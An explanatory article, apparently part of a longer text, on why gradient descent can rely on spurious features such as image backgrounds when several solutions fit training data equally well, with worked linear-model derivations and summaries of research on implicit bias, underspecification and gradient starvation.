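# Why gradient descent can settle on a spurious feature when several solutions fit the training data equally well

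## Why the training loss cannot tell some solutions apart

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, which underlie image recognition and language models. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Its output also depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which usually start out random. Training requires a set of inputs with their correct answers, called labels. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs on those inputs are from the labels, and equals zero when they match. Gradient descent changes all the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

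A network has to learn the intended rule from examples alone, and more than one rule can fit the same examples. Gradient descent often settles on the rule that is easiest to compute, even if that rule fails on inputs unlike the training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cows well but fails when one appears on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so grass was enough to predict "cow".

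### Two features, one label

A feature is a property of the input that a network can compute and use to predict the label. In the much-studied Waterbirds dataset, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists gulls, pelicans and mallards among the waterbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The bird's shape is the core feature, meaning that it defines the intended task and still predicts the label when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but not in general.

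A spurious feature that is also easy to compute is a shortcut. Some spurious features may be hard to compute, such as a barely visible scanner mark on a medical image. Some definitions, however, such as the one in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), require a spurious feature to be simple.

Suppose that the training set consists of four pictures, with +1 standing for water and −1 for land.

| Picture | Background (b) | Bird shape (s) | Label (y) |
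|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on the ocean | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mallard on a lake | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Woodpecker in a broadleaf forest | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wren in a bamboo forest | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A network could output the background value b, the shape value s, or their average (b + s)/2. Each of these equals the label in every row, so each has zero loss. Any other mixture w_b·b + w_s·s also has zero loss if the two weights add up to 1, because that is the only condition the four rows impose. The rules give different outputs for a picture missing from the table, such as a mallard in a forest, where b is −1 and s is +1. The background rule gives −1 (landbird), the shape rule gives +1 (waterbird), and the average gives 0, which favors neither class.

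### What the gradient contains

The bird table is an instance of a general fact. Write θ for the list of all weights, xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th training input and its label, and f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's output. With a squared-error loss over n examples,

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

In this formula, the weights affect the loss only through the n outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on the training inputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. When the loss is above zero, networks with different outputs can also have the same loss, because different errors can add up to the same total. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) points out that equal training loss fixes only the overall size of the errors.

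To find the direction of each step, gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and the chain rule splits that derivative into two factors:

∂L/∂θⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ) · ∂f(xᵢ; θ)/∂θⱼ.

The left-hand factor is the output error on example i. The right-hand factor is how sensitive that output is to a small change in weight j. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives the same split for losses in general, with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output in place of the error. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the effect for a simple classifier, where badly wrong predictions change the weights a lot and correct ones hardly change them.

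The network's internal rule affects the error factor only through its outputs, but it also determines the sensitivities. Rules that give the same outputs therefore have the same training loss, but training can follow different paths from them. Suppose the background reaches the network as ±3 and the shape as ±1. An error common to all the pictures changes the background weight three times as much as the shape weight, and each unit of change in the background weight moves the output three times as far. As a result, the background's contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. The background here has greater availability, which means the network can extract it more easily from the input, regardless of how reliable it is.

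The same two factors determine how training changes the outputs for pictures outside the training set. A step that corrects one example also shifts the outputs for other inputs that depend on the same weights. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) expresses this shift as the loss derivative on the training example times a measure of how similarly the two outputs respond to changes in the weights. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, draws an analogy with mechanics in which the prediction gap supplies the force and the similarity between examples shapes how it acts. The loss contains no term for the mallard in the forest, but training on the gull and the woodpecker still changes the model's output for it.

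Once the loss reaches zero, every error is zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights stop moving. This happens under both the background rule and the shape rule, so nothing pushes a network from one to the other. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) note in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that with D weights and n examples that impose independent conditions, the zero-loss weights form a surface of D − n dimensions rather than isolated points.

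Some training methods do push the weights along that surface. One is to add label noise, which means randomly changing the labels during training. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes how training with such noise first brings the loss to zero and then moves among the zero-loss solutions; the result does not cover training without the noise. This movement is slow, and Li and colleagues show that it leads towards places where the loss curves less steeply. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also separates solutions with equal training loss, because it depends directly on the weights. In the bird table it would favour the average, since ½² + ½² is less than 1² + 0². The usual classification loss approaches zero without reaching it, so a faint push persists and keeps raising the margin, the amount by which the output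 favours the correct label. None of these effects depends on which feature the designers had in mind.

### Harmless ties and consequential ones

Many different sets of weights give a neural network the same training loss because they compute the same function, so it does not matter which of them training finds. For example, swapping two neurons, the units that make up a layer, along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and other changes of weights that preserve the output on every possible input.

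Real training runs show the effect. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compares runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Compared unit by unit, the internal activations of two runs had almost nothing in common, with a median cosine similarity within 0.005 of zero. But their similarity was between 0.88 and 0.99 on an index that ignores how the units are arranged, where 1 is a perfect match.

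Other weight changes preserve the outputs on a particular set of inputs but alter them elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues call these data-dependent symmetries, and switching from the shape rule to the background rule is one example. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) propose detecting the difference by altering one attribute of the input, such as the background, and checking whether the loss rises. Two networks count as mechanistically similar if the same alterations leave the loss of both unchanged.

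They also asked whether dissimilar networks lie in separate regions of low loss. They trained one image classifier on pictures in which the position of a small box gave away the label, and another on the same pictures without the box. A straight line between the two sets of weights crossed a region of worse performance, but they easily found a curved path that avoided it. They also derive from earlier theorems that, with enough weights, a continuous low-loss path must exist between any two such solutions. This result describes the shape of the loss and does not imply that gradient descent would follow the path.

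### Exact ties, near ties and worse features that win

In the four-row table, the two features agree on every training example, so the solutions built on them have the same loss. *AIM* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background likewise match in all training pictures, and another in which 5% of them mismatch. Pictures whose background agrees with the label are majority examples, and the mismatched ones are minority examples. The minority share, m, is the fraction of the training set made up of minority examples. The background's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and it falls as m rises.

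At m = 0.05, the training losses nearly tie, differing only because of a small share of examples. The background rule has an error of 2 on each minority picture and none elsewhere, so its loss is 2m, or 0.1. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5. Using the background alone therefore removes four fifths of that loss, and the shape has an advantage only in the remaining fifth.

Even the last fifth may not lead the network to the shape rule. A network with enough weights can memorize the exceptions by their incidental details and keep using the background for the rest, which brings the loss back to zero, the same as the shape rule's. Sagawa and colleagues reported results that look much like this. Their training set had 4,795 pictures, of which about 240 were minority examples, including 56 waterbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way classified every training picture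 correctly. On new pictures, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was 60.0% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

With early stopping, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 7.1% even on the training pictures, as one would expect if the network learned the background first. But waterbirds are also the rarer class (if 56 is 5% of them, there are about 1,120), so a bias towards the more common label may explain part of the low accuracy.

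Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple functions of the input where more complex ones would fit as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a learner leaves a simple shortcut for a more complex rule only when the complex rule shortens the description of the data by more than the extra length needed to describe the rule itself. At a fixed m, a larger training set contains more exceptions to the shortcut, so the complex rule shortens the description of the data by more.

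There is also the case of a spurious feature that is clearly less predictive than the core feature and that the network prefers anyway. A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how this can come about. Its input has two numbers, a core feature of strength β_c that always matches the label and a spurious one of strength β_s that matches it except in a share m of cases. The spurious feature dominates early learning when

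β_s(1 − 2m) > β_c.

The left side is the initial push on the spurious weight, reduced by the minority examples that push it the other way, and the right side is the push on the core weight. If the background is more than twice as strong as the shape, its weight can still grow faster at first even when the background misleads in one picture out of four. The condition concerns the course of training, and an early lead may not last. Controlled experiments on nonlinear networks have measured how far a feature's ease of learning can outweigh its reliability.

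### Why a held-out test does not break the tie

Researchers usually check a trained network on a held-out test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training. If bird and background match throughout the source, they also match in the test set, so the background rule and the shape rule both score 100%. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with small images of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so a network could tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels or location. A simple network did very well on new images from the same source, but its accuracy dropped to chance when location no longer matched the category.

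An exact tie can also arise by chance in a small sample. With m = 0.05 in the source, a training set of 20 pictures has a 36% chance of containing no minority examples. A large held-out set would then contain some, but the background rule would still score 95% on it, so the evidence against the rule would be weak. Test pictures have to be chosen so that the features conflict. The Waterbirds test set divides each kind of bird evenly between water and land, so the background rule is right half the time, but building such a set requires someone to have thought of the background beforehand. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a finite record of inputs and outputs cannot identify the internal computation behind it, and suggests also recording the network's internal activations.

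### Underspecified and structural failures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equal held-out performance but different behaviour elsewhere. This can also happen outside neural networks, as in the paper's example of a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days fits as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. But pairs that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the pair that gradient descent returns depends on its starting value of D.

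D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified failure from structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. Their example of structural failure is a network that diagnosed skin cancer and relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may carry information that the doctor had but the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored them would score worse on data from the same source. The bird pictures would be a structural case if they were so blurred that shape determined the label only nine times in ten. The best predictor would then use the background as well. With sharp pictures, shape alone is enough to reach the lowest possible loss, so relying on the background is an underspecified failure, whether the background predicts the label as well as shape does, nearly as well, or clearly worse.

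In a structural failure, giving up the spurious feature lowers held-out accuracy, whereas in an underspecified one a model that follows the intended rule can score just as well. D'Amour and colleagues add that structural failures should recur in the same form each time the model is trained, while underspecified ones should vary with arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They found such variation in several applications. This test is more reliable when failures vary than when they recur. If the background is much more available than the shape, gradient descent may arrive at the background rule from nearly every starting point, and the uniform failure would then come from the path of training rather than an advantage in the loss.

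## Two features in a linear model, worked out in full

With only two weights, it is possible to calculate exactly how much of a trained model's output comes from each feature. Let the label z be +1 or −1, and let both features always equal z, so that they form an exact tie. The spurious feature enters the input at scale 3 and the core feature at scale 1, which makes the input the pair (3z, z). A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

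f = w₁·3z + w₂·z = (3w₁ + w₂)z.

Since z² is 1, the squared loss is the same for both labels:

L = ½(3w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

As in the bird table, the training loss is zero along a line of weights, here 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. The line includes (⅓, 0), which uses only the spurious feature, and (0, 1), which uses only the core feature.

### One layer of weights

Write r = 1 − 3w₁ − w₂ for the part of the label that the output still misses. If the steps are small, training is close to a continuous movement in a time t, equal to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The weights then change at the rates

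dw₁/dt = 3r and dw₂/dt = r.

w₁ moves three times as fast as w₂, whatever r is. Both weights start at zero, so w₁ equals 3w₂ throughout training. Substituting this into 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives 10w₂ = 1, so training ends at w₂ = 0.1 and w₁ = 0.3. The spurious feature supplies 3 × 0.3 = 90% of the output and the core feature 10%. On an input where the two disagree, the output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 times the true label, so the prediction matches the spurious feature and is wrong.

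The shares are in the ratio of the squared scales, 9 to 1, the same ratio as the speeds in the bird example. With scales of 1.5 and 1, the ratio is 2.25 to 1, so the shares are about 69% and 31%.

This solution, (0.3, 0.1), also has the smallest sum of squares among all pairs with zero loss. Its sum is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for the spurious feature alone and 1 for the core feature alone. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in general, when many weight settings give zero squared loss, gradient descent from the origin ends at the one with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector. A feature with a large scale needs only a small weight, so using it adds little to the norm.

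The starting weights matter because c = w₁ − 3w₂ stays constant during training (its rate of change is 3r − 3r = 0). The spurious feature's final share is 0.9 + 0.3c. Small random starting weights, say within 0.01 of zero, change this share from 90% by at most 1.2 percentage points. But a model that starts at (0, 0.5), already relying on the core feature, has c = −1.5 and ends with a spurious share of 45%, so the core feature determines the prediction when the two conflict.

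A larger experiment also suggests that the starting weights affect which feature a network uses. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) trained an image classifier to tell dogs from cats when 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network depended on colour when it started from random weights, but it depended more on the animal when it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes both animals. The earlier training may also have made the animal's appearance easier to extract, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting point as cleanly as the equation does.

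The shares also depend on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. This cancels the factor of 3 here, so both weights grow equally and end at 0.25, which gives shares of 75% and 25%.

### Two layers of weights

Now replace each weight by a product of two, w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂, as in a network with a second layer. The model can still compute only linear functions of the input, but training takes a different path. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse this kind of model and show that two paired weights that start equal in size stay equal. The gradient for u₁ now contains v₁ as a factor, and the other way round, so

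dw₁/dt = u₁·(3r·u₁) + v₁·(3r·v₁) = 6r·w₁,

because u₁² and v₁² both equal w₁. By the same steps, dw₂/dt = 2r·w₂. Each product grows in proportion to its own size, and the spurious product has three times the growth rate. If the core product grows by a factor g over the whole of training, the spurious product grows by g³.

Let both products start at 0.001, and let g be the factor by which the core product grows. Training ends when 3 × 0.001·g³ + 0.001·g = 1, or 3g³ + g = 1000, which gives g ≈ 6.92. The core product has grown about sevenfold, to 0.0069, and the spurious product about 331-fold, to 0.331, so the spurious feature supplies 99.3% of the output. If the spurious feature's scale is 1.5 instead of 3, and the core feature's scale is still 1, the spurious product grows by a factor of g^1.5. Training then ends when 1.5g^1.5 + g = 1000, which gives g ≈ 72.6.

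| Scales (spurious and core) | Spurious share, one layer | Spurious share, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 90% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 and 1 | 69% | 93% |

Smaller starting values give the spurious feature an even larger share. If both products start at 0.000001, its share for scales 3 and 1 is 99.993%. If all the weights start at exactly zero, they never change, because each weight's gradient contains the other weight in its product as a factor. Unequal starting values can offset the difference in scale, but for the two features to end with equal shares, the core product would have to start at about 0.091, roughly ninety times the spurious product's starting value.

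Woodworth and colleagues derive the general rule for a version whose output starts at zero regardless of how large the starting weights are. When the starting weights are very large, training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares, as in the one-layer model. When they are very small, training approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which in this example is (⅓, 0), the spurious feature alone. The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* adds that the relative sizes of the starting weights matter as well as their overall size.

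A preference for a few strong features is often useful, but it does harm when the strong feature is the spurious one. Woodworth and colleagues show that when the label depends on only a few of many inputs, gradient descent can find those inputs from far fewer examples if it starts from small weights rather than large ones.

The second layer also changes the timing of learning. In the one-layer model, the missing part r shrinks as exp(−10t), fastest at the beginning. The two-layer model starts slowly and then speeds up. With starting products of 0.001, its output reaches only about 6% of its final value at t = 0.5, 55% at t = 1 and 96% at t = 1.5. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived such long plateaus and rapid transitions for linear networks with several layers. With three equal weights in each product and the same starting product, the spurious share rises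 to 99.7%. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) found that two-layer models need exponentially small starting values to learn features strictly one at a time, while deeper models need much less extreme ones.

Gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, which need not be the spurious one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a recent optimiser that gives all the independent directions of a weight matrix's update the same size. In theory, for two-layer linear networks, gradient descent from small weights learns components in order of strength, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. The experiment used handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also gave away the digit. Gradient descent reached the higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel when the training pixel was faint, but Muon did better as it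 grew brighter. This reversal is what one would expect if relative strength decides which feature is learned first, although the agreement with the linear theory is only qualitative because the network was nonlinear.

### A loss that never reaches zero

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or its extension to several classes, the cross-entropy loss. For a two-class problem with margin M (the output multiplied by the true label), the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), which is never zero. If the weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them all doubles every margin and lowers the loss. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training, and the direction in which they grow determines how the model classifies.

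Training data are linearly separable if some linear model classifies every example correctly. Soudry and colleagues proved that on such data, gradient descent on a linear model with small enough steps tends towards the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. In this direction, the smallest margin on any training example is as large as possible for weights of a given length. It is also the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent tends towards it because the loss has an exponential tail. Examples with large margins soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the examples with the smallest margins determine its direction.

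For the two-feature example, the shortest vector with 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 is again (0.3, 0.1), so the spurious feature's share is 90% and the core feature's is 10%. This time the starting point has no effect on the limit, but training can approach the limit very slowly. Suppose the weights start at (0, 5), where the core feature supplies the whole output and the loss is already 0.0067. Training adds multiples of (3, 1), so after it has added s(3, 1), the spurious feature supplies 9s and the core feature 5 + s. The two contributions are equal when the loss is about 0.00001. The spurious share reaches 80% at a loss of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and 89% only below 10⁻¹⁹⁵. Soudry and colleagues prove that the distance to the limit generally shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the training time.

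Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found the same difficulty in models whose weights are products of parameters. With this kind of loss, the size of the initial weights no longer affects the eventual limit, but some of the limiting behaviour appears only at training losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At realistic losses, the solution lies between the known extremes. The maximum-margin theorem therefore describes the solution that the weights move toward, but training may stop long before they get close to it.

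*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that this pull can make a linear model depend more on a shortcut than on a core feature that fully determines the label, even when the model has no excess weights.

### What a few minority examples change

If we add one minority example, with input (−3z, z), to the two-feature data, the weights must satisfy both 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that does so is (0, 1). This one example therefore reduces the spurious share in the limit from 90% to zero, however many majority examples there are.

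Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why real classifiers use the background when shape alone would do, if the maximum-margin solution ignores the spurious feature in such a simple case. To rule out easier explanations, they consider only tasks in which a linear rule on the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and the spurious feature is binary and independent of the core feature given the label. They find two reasons why classifiers still use the spurious feature in these tasks.

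The one they call statistical skew comes from the slowness of training. Suppose that both features have scale 1 and the loss is e^(−M), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. Let P be the margin on majority examples (core weight plus spurious weight) and Q the margin on minority examples (core weight minus spurious weight). Then

dP/dt = 2(1 − m)e^(−P) and dQ/dt = 2m·e^(−Q).

If both weights start at zero, the solution is e^P = 1 + 2(1 − m)t and e^Q = 1 + 2mt. The spurious weight is half the difference between P and Q, and it rises towards ½ ln((1 − m)/m), which is 1.47 for m = 0.05. It shrinks relative to the core weight only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of t. The spurious weight is 62% of the core weight at t = 10, 24% at t = 1,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000. The model classifies its minority examples correctly, but at t = 10 a misleading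 background 1.6 times as strong as those in training would flip its answer. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the same logarithmic decay holds for their whole class of tasks if the maximum-margin solution ignores the spurious feature. They also prove that the decay is slower when the minority share is smaller.

They also isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed, and trained on both. For comparison, they repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Repeating images adds no new points, so it would not change a linear model's maximum-margin solution. The networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the added feature, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs.

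The other cause, geometric skew, affects the maximum-margin solution itself. In real images the core feature is spread over many numbers, and some examples are harder to separate than others. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weight vector needed to classify a training set by its core features grows longer as the set gets larger. They did not prove this, but guessed that it happens because larger sets contain more hard examples. A classifier can therefore keep its weight vector shorter by using the background for the majority and fitting core features mainly to the few minority examples.

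The saving depends on q, the length needed to classify the minority examples alone by core features divided by the length needed to classify all the examples that way. If the spurious feature has scale 1, its weight in the maximum-margin solution lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1. For q = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6, so flipping the background subtracts at least 1.2 from the margin. Every training example has a margin of at least 1 before the flip, and those with the smallest margins are misclassified after it. For q = 0.9 the weight is at most 0.11. In the four-point case the core feature has the same value for every example of a class, so q is 1 and the upper bound is zero.

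### When memorising costs less

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, give a related account in which the core feature is noisy and the model can memorise. Their linear model receives a core feature, a spurious feature and many random inputs unrelated to the label. Because there are so many random inputs, the random parts of two examples are almost at right angles. Adding weight along one example's random part therefore changes the output for that example and hardly affects any other, so the model can memorise exceptions one by one.

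Suppose, as a simplification, that the random parts of 1,000 training examples each have length 1 and are exactly at right angles, so that shifting one example's output by d adds d² to the squared length of the weight vector. Suppose also that m is 0.05 and the model puts a weight of 1 on the background. The 950 majority examples have a margin of 1. The 50 minority examples have a margin of −1, and each needs a shift of 2, which adds 4 to the squared length. The total is 1 + 200 = 201. If the model uses the bird's shape instead, but blur makes the shape point to the wrong label in 20% of pictures, it has to memorise 200 examples and the total is 801. The weight vector that uses the background is therefore shorter. If the shape were always right, its total would be 1 and it would have the advantage, as in the four-point case.

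Sagawa and colleagues prove this more generally. The weight norm needed to fit the training data grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. When at most one example in 2,001 is a minority example and the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one, a model with enough random inputs gets at least two thirds of new examples wrong in the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst. Without the random inputs, the model cannot memorise the training examples, and its error in its worst combination can stay below a quarter if the loss gives each combination equal total weight.

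They saw the same pattern in images when they weighted the loss in this way. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women. The error on the worst combination of hair colour and gender was 25.6% for the narrowest network and above 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training picture. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for a model too small to fit the training data and at least 42.4% for those that fitted it fully. Without the weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst combination, so size is not the whole explanation. In artificial data, the harm from size disappeared when they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the majority and minority equally large, and both results fit the memorising account.

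### Fast and slow directions

The rates in the two-weight model are a special case of a more general formula. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a step on each training example moves the output for every other. In a linear model with one layer it stays constant during training, and in a very wide network of a certain kind it nearly does. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error across the training examples that shrink without changing shape, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue λᵢ. With squared loss and step size η, the fraction of the error along eigenvector i that remains after t steps is

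exp(−ηλᵢt).

With the exact tie and scales of 3 and 1, the label pattern has an eigenvalue of 3² + 1² = 10 (averaged over the examples). At ηt = 0.3, an eigenvalue of 10 leaves 5% of the error, while an eigenvalue of 1 leaves 74%. The loss depends on only one combination of the two weights, so c never changes.

Minority examples turn the zero eigenvalue into a small positive one. With m = 0.05 and the same scales, the eigenvalues are 9.83 and 0.17, and the smaller one determines how fast the model learns to separate background from shape. The only solution with zero loss is now the core feature alone. Yet at ηt = 0.3, starting from zero, the background contributes 0.75 to the output and the shape 0.13. The shape's contribution overtakes the background's only at ηt ≈ 3.2. If training stops before then, the model follows the background when the two conflict.

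Weight decay has a similar effect without early stopping. Suppose we add a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the mean squared error in this example. With λ = 0.1, the background ends up contributing 0.30 and the shape 0.67. With λ = 1, the background contributes 0.64 and the shape 0.21. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse the case in which both features consist of many numbers. Without a penalty, and with enough varied data to fix a single solution, linear regression on average learns no dependence on the spurious feature. A penalty introduces this dependence, and the penalty that gives the best predictions on data from the same source lies in a range where raising it increases the dependence. Tuning on ordinary held-out data would therefore tend to leave some of the dependence in place.

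Lim and colleagues study data that fall into clusters, as pictures with similar backgrounds do. They prove that linear networks learn features shared by large clusters faster, because those features have larger eigenvalues. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for a cluster is the average variance within clusters plus the product of the cluster's share of the data and its centre's squared distance from the origin. When the variance and the distance are both 1, a cluster with 95% of the examples has an eigenvalue of 1.95 and one with 5% has an eigenvalue of 1.05.

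They also prove that large clusters still have more influence after training converges, again because of the variance within clusters. In the same example, the final weight on a cluster's direction is its share divided by its eigenvalue, which gives 0.49 for the large cluster and 0.05 for the small one. With a variance of 0.01, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.83. The variance acts here much like the weight penalty, shrinking the weight on rare directions most. This result assumes squared loss, so the imbalance can arise without a pull towards large margins, and Lim and colleagues show that it can persist under methods that limit the margin.

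Their evidence from ResNet-18, a standard image network, is weaker. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels the network had in effect learned matched the high-eigenvalue directions better than the true labels did. But the researchers constructed those labels using the network's own predictions, and the gap was small. On Waterbirds with squared loss, it averaged 0.018, with a spread of 0.008 over five runs.

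### What the linear models leave out

All of these models take the features as inputs, and the scales of 3 and 1 are assumptions. In a real network, the scales would depend on the images, the architecture and what training has already changed. The network also has to compute a feature such as a bird's shape from many pixels using nonlinear operations, and a linear model of the raw pixels may be unable to represent it.

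In a variant of the two-feature example, the spurious feature still equals z, but the core feature is split across two inputs, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1 at random, with z = x₂x₃. The two inputs together determine the label, but each alone is right only half the time. If their linear weights start at zero, the gradient on those weights, averaged over all cases, is also zero, so the model's output comes entirely from the spurious feature, even when that feature has a scale of 0.01. Adding minority examples would not make the model use the core feature, because no linear model can compute the product. A nonlinear network can, but it first has to form hidden units that respond to the combination, and before it does, fitting the spurious feature may remove most of the error that would drive their growth.

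A fixed kernel does not capture that process, because the directions and their eigenvalues would change as the hidden units form. Even when a network can represent a nonlinear rule, training may not find it. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studies two-layer networks with a standard nonlinearity on artificial data clusters whose best boundary is curved. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible.

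## What has been proved for nonlinear networks

Once a nonlinear network has learned an easy feature, there may be too little error left to train hidden units to detect a complex one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

### Gradient starvation

With the logistic loss, an example of margin M contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^M). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Suppose the background alone gives a picture of a gull on the ocean a margin of 5. The picture then contributes about 75 times less to the gradient for the weights that detect the gull's shape than it did at margin 0. A mallard in a forest, to which the same background gives a margin of −5, has a factor of 0.993. Minority examples like this one therefore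 still contribute strongly to the gradient, but there are none in a training set that background and shape fit equally well.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed that the most frequent features in a dataset can keep a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. Their proofs concern the speed of learning and rest on strong assumptions, including that inputs from the two classes never point in similar directions. In the simplest case, where each class repeats a single input and the two inputs have the same length, the network reaches a given confidence on a class with 90% of the examples about nine times sooner than on the other class.

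*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines the effect. In the bird example, the background starves the shape if strengthening the background would weaken the trained network's response to the shape. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof uses the logistic loss with weight decay, which gives training a finite end point, so the result concerns the final network and not only the order of learning. However, the proof relies on a fixed neural tangent kernel, so it does not cover the formation of new features.

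In an experiment from the same paper, an ordinary two-layer network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary, but spectral decoupling, a penalty on the size of the outputs, restored it.

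### An exact tie between a linear feature and a slab feature

Starvation explains why a feature that has fallen behind stays behind. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) prove a result that also shows why the complex feature falls behind. Each of their inputs has d numbers. The first is a linear feature, which equals the label. The second is a three-slab feature, which is 0 when the label is −1, and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, when the label is +1. The rest are random noise. Either feature alone determines the label, so both fit the training data equally well, but the linear feature needs one threshold and the slab feature needs two, one on each side of zero.

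The network has one layer of ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For one such unit, let w₁ be the weight on the linear feature, w₂ the weight on the slab feature, S the length of the vector of noise weights and v the weight on the unit's output. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − M), which pushes with constant force until the margin reaches 1 and then stops. As long as every example has a margin below 1, the weights change, apart from sampling error, at the rates

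dw₁/dt = (v/4)·[2 + Φ((w₁ + w₂)/S) + Φ((w₁ − w₂)/S) − 2Φ(w₁/S)],

dw₂/dt = (v/4)·[Φ((w₁ + w₂)/S) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/S)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z.

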